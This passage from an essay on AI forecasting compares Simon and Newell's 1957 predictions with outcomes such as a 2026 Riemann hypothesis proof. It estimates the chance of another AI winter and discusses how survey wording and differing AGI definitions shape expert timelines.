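The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. Programs had proved minor new theorems long before 2026, but the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is important by any standard. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) dates the machine-checked proof of the hypothesis to November 2026, 59 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. A strict reader could still object that Simon and Newell wrote "discover and prove", but Bernhard Riemann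 stated the hypothesis in 1859.

The music prediction is even harder to judge, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to be satisfied. The blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's remark in the speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music. He had heard from "a competent judge" that the result was aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, the prediction was nearly true when he made it.

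Simon never gave up on the four predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding that some people never seem to learn. He may have meant that they pointed in the right direction, but they failed as forecasts of what would happen by 1967.

Simon's 1960 claim was about what machines would be able to do, whether or not employers used them. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes his forecast that, as a result, more people would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer would be scientists and executives. Machines still can't do every job in an organisation, and even people who build them don't expect this very soon. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half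 of the Anthropic staff it surveyed expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by 2030, which is a bold forecast but well short of Simon's.

Simon and Newell made these predictions under their cautious name, complex information processing, and the speech presented the work as an advance in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Operations research could handle problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known method, but most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Simon and Newell were optimistic because they thought they now had the elements of a theory of how people solve the other kind of problem, and that any large, fast computer could therefore be programmed to show intuition and insight. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples, but he and Newell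 made the mistake of generalising from them.

In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, an unimpressed reader advised anyone who wanted to become a prophet with honour in his own time to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions.

### Will there be another winter?

Many people conclude from failures like these that AI has had winters before, so we should expect another. We can estimate how likely that is from the seventy years since the Dartmouth summer of 1956. If there was one winter in that time, the simplest estimate is that a winter has a 1 in 70 chance of starting in any given year. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 1 − (69/70)¹⁰, or about 13 per cent. If there were two winters, the yearly chance is 2 in 70, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (68/70)¹⁰, or about 25 per cent.

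The answer therefore nearly doubles if the 1970s count as a winter, which historians dispute. It also depends on the country. The case for two winters is strongest for Britain, while in South Korea funding for AI kept rising during the American winter.

Even if everyone agreed on the count, one winter in 70 years is very weak evidence about how often winters happen. If they were common enough to bring nearly five in 70 years on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more than one, and the chance of a winter in the next ten years would be 49 per cent. If they came only once in about 1,400 years on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of having seen one by now, but the chance for the next ten years would be under 1 per cent. So a forecaster can't rule out much between 1 and 49 per cent for the next ten years.

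The calculation also treats all years alike, although a winter can only follow a period of high interest and funding, like the present one. Counting booms instead would suggest a much higher risk, because the expert-system boom ended in a winter, but this is also a sample of one.

AI funding has changed too. Haigh writes that early AI was so vulnerable to decisions by government agencies because a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed very expensive computers, and they had produced little that anyone else would pay for. The first two reasons are still roughly true of today's leading companies, but the third is not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. No single official can cut off that income. But investors can still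 leave quickly, as they did when the expert-system companies failed, so private funding may change what would cause an AI winter more than it changes the risk of one.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think another AI winter remains plausible and list several possible causes: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. They use "winter" to mean a period when research advances slow down, whereas historians usually mean a fall in funding and interest. Speech recognition kept improving while expert-system companies were closing, which shows that the two don't always happen together, so forecasters who predict another winter should say which kind they mean.

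### Have forecasters been too early or too late?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed a small set of old predictions of human-level AI. According to a review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues, which language models mostly drafted and people checked, the two found that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. If forecasters still did this, their predicted dates would move about a year later every year.

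Forecasters have recently moved their dates for AGI closer. On Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, the median date was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven. The new date could still be wrong, but the saying that AGI is "always 20 years away" no longer describes what forecasters predict.

Many forecasts about specific AI abilities can now be compared with results, and most of the ones Todd checked underestimated the pace of progress. Some were about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which OpenAI's o3 model reached the median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early, with a score of 24 per cent. In August 2025 Todd predicted scores of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and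 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

Todd found that the general public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

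Todd is judging a debate in which he has taken a side. He wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own misses, such as giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Some cautious forecasts held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

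Mathematics gives the clearest comparison with 1957. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One question was when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. The combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Todd reports that the median answer in a similar survey in December 2024 was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in 2026.

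Simon and Newell expected an important theorem decades too early, but the researchers of 2023 expected a very hard one about 24 years too late. Moving the 2023 forecast later to correct for the field's history of optimism would have made it less accurate.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would outdo people at everything, and the answers differed greatly depending on which name the question used. They asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

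| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile because the researchers put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and writing notes. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier.

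Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the first question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

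A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, answers to the first wording put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two wordings equal weight. It also depends on how analysts turn each person's three answers into a curve and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgements, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

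Sometimes the same name has two definitions. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition is much easier to meet than one that requires doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to definitions, but at one point they attach the easier one to the 2047 forecast, which used the stricter one.

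A newer survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), asks mostly about checkable events. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The words "substantially help" turned out to matter, because Alpoge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof might not have counted if the question had required a machine to work entirely alone.

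### What Legg and Hassabis are predicting

Two founders of DeepMind made forecasts in the autumn of 2026 that look slightly different but may not conflict. In October, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, as Digg reported.

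Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and almost no human could pass the test he proposes. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had done by 1915. A system could therefore meet Legg's standard in 2027 and fail Hassabis's test that same year, and both men's forecasts could still be right.

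Others in the industry think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. So there is no way to tell whether Huang and Hassabis disagree about what Astra can do or only about what to call it.

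Definitions can't explain all the disagreement. Sacher and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic's staff the same question: would AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? Among the staff, 91 per cent expected it, compared with 39 per cent of the public. "Nobel-level" is somewhat vague, but a gap this large probably reflects different beliefs about how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's staff know the technology better than most people do, and they also have a stake in its success.

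### Tasks, tests and dates

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by stating a task, a test and a date instead of using grand terms such as "AGI". Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this when they listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general ability. People who disagree about what "AGI" means can still agree on whether a system has done eight of the ten.

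Forecasts are clearer when they keep tasks separate. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the expert panel's results, reports that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In this scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. AI has already done something like the research part in mathematics, but if it never writes the novels, it's unclear whether the scenario will have come true. A reader also argued that the organisers had misreported what the answers to this question meant, which is a risk when one number covers several events.

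Precise tests have drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting website has to narrow "AGI" to something it can check, and that narrower targets are usually easier to reach. The dates on such sites are therefore probably too early for anyone who means something broader by "AGI." Tests also stop being useful, often within two years, as developers tune their systems to them or the questions leak into the training data.

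A bigger omission is what happens after a system passes the test. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first appearance, its use in ordinary products and work, and its measurable effects on the economy. In American factories, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may spread faster because a company can release software to everyone at once. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

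So far, AI's effects on employment and productivity have been small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Most of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. The survey came before the strongest models of 2026. But in July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, still saw no significant impact on the American labour market.

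Simon and Newell's chess prediction specified a task, a test and a date, so everyone can agree that it came true 30 years late. But it was a poor guide to progress on the other things they expected. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, computers could not do most of an executive's job, and Deep Blue could not have drafted a sick-leave policy, which Simon had used in his speech as an example of a harder problem.
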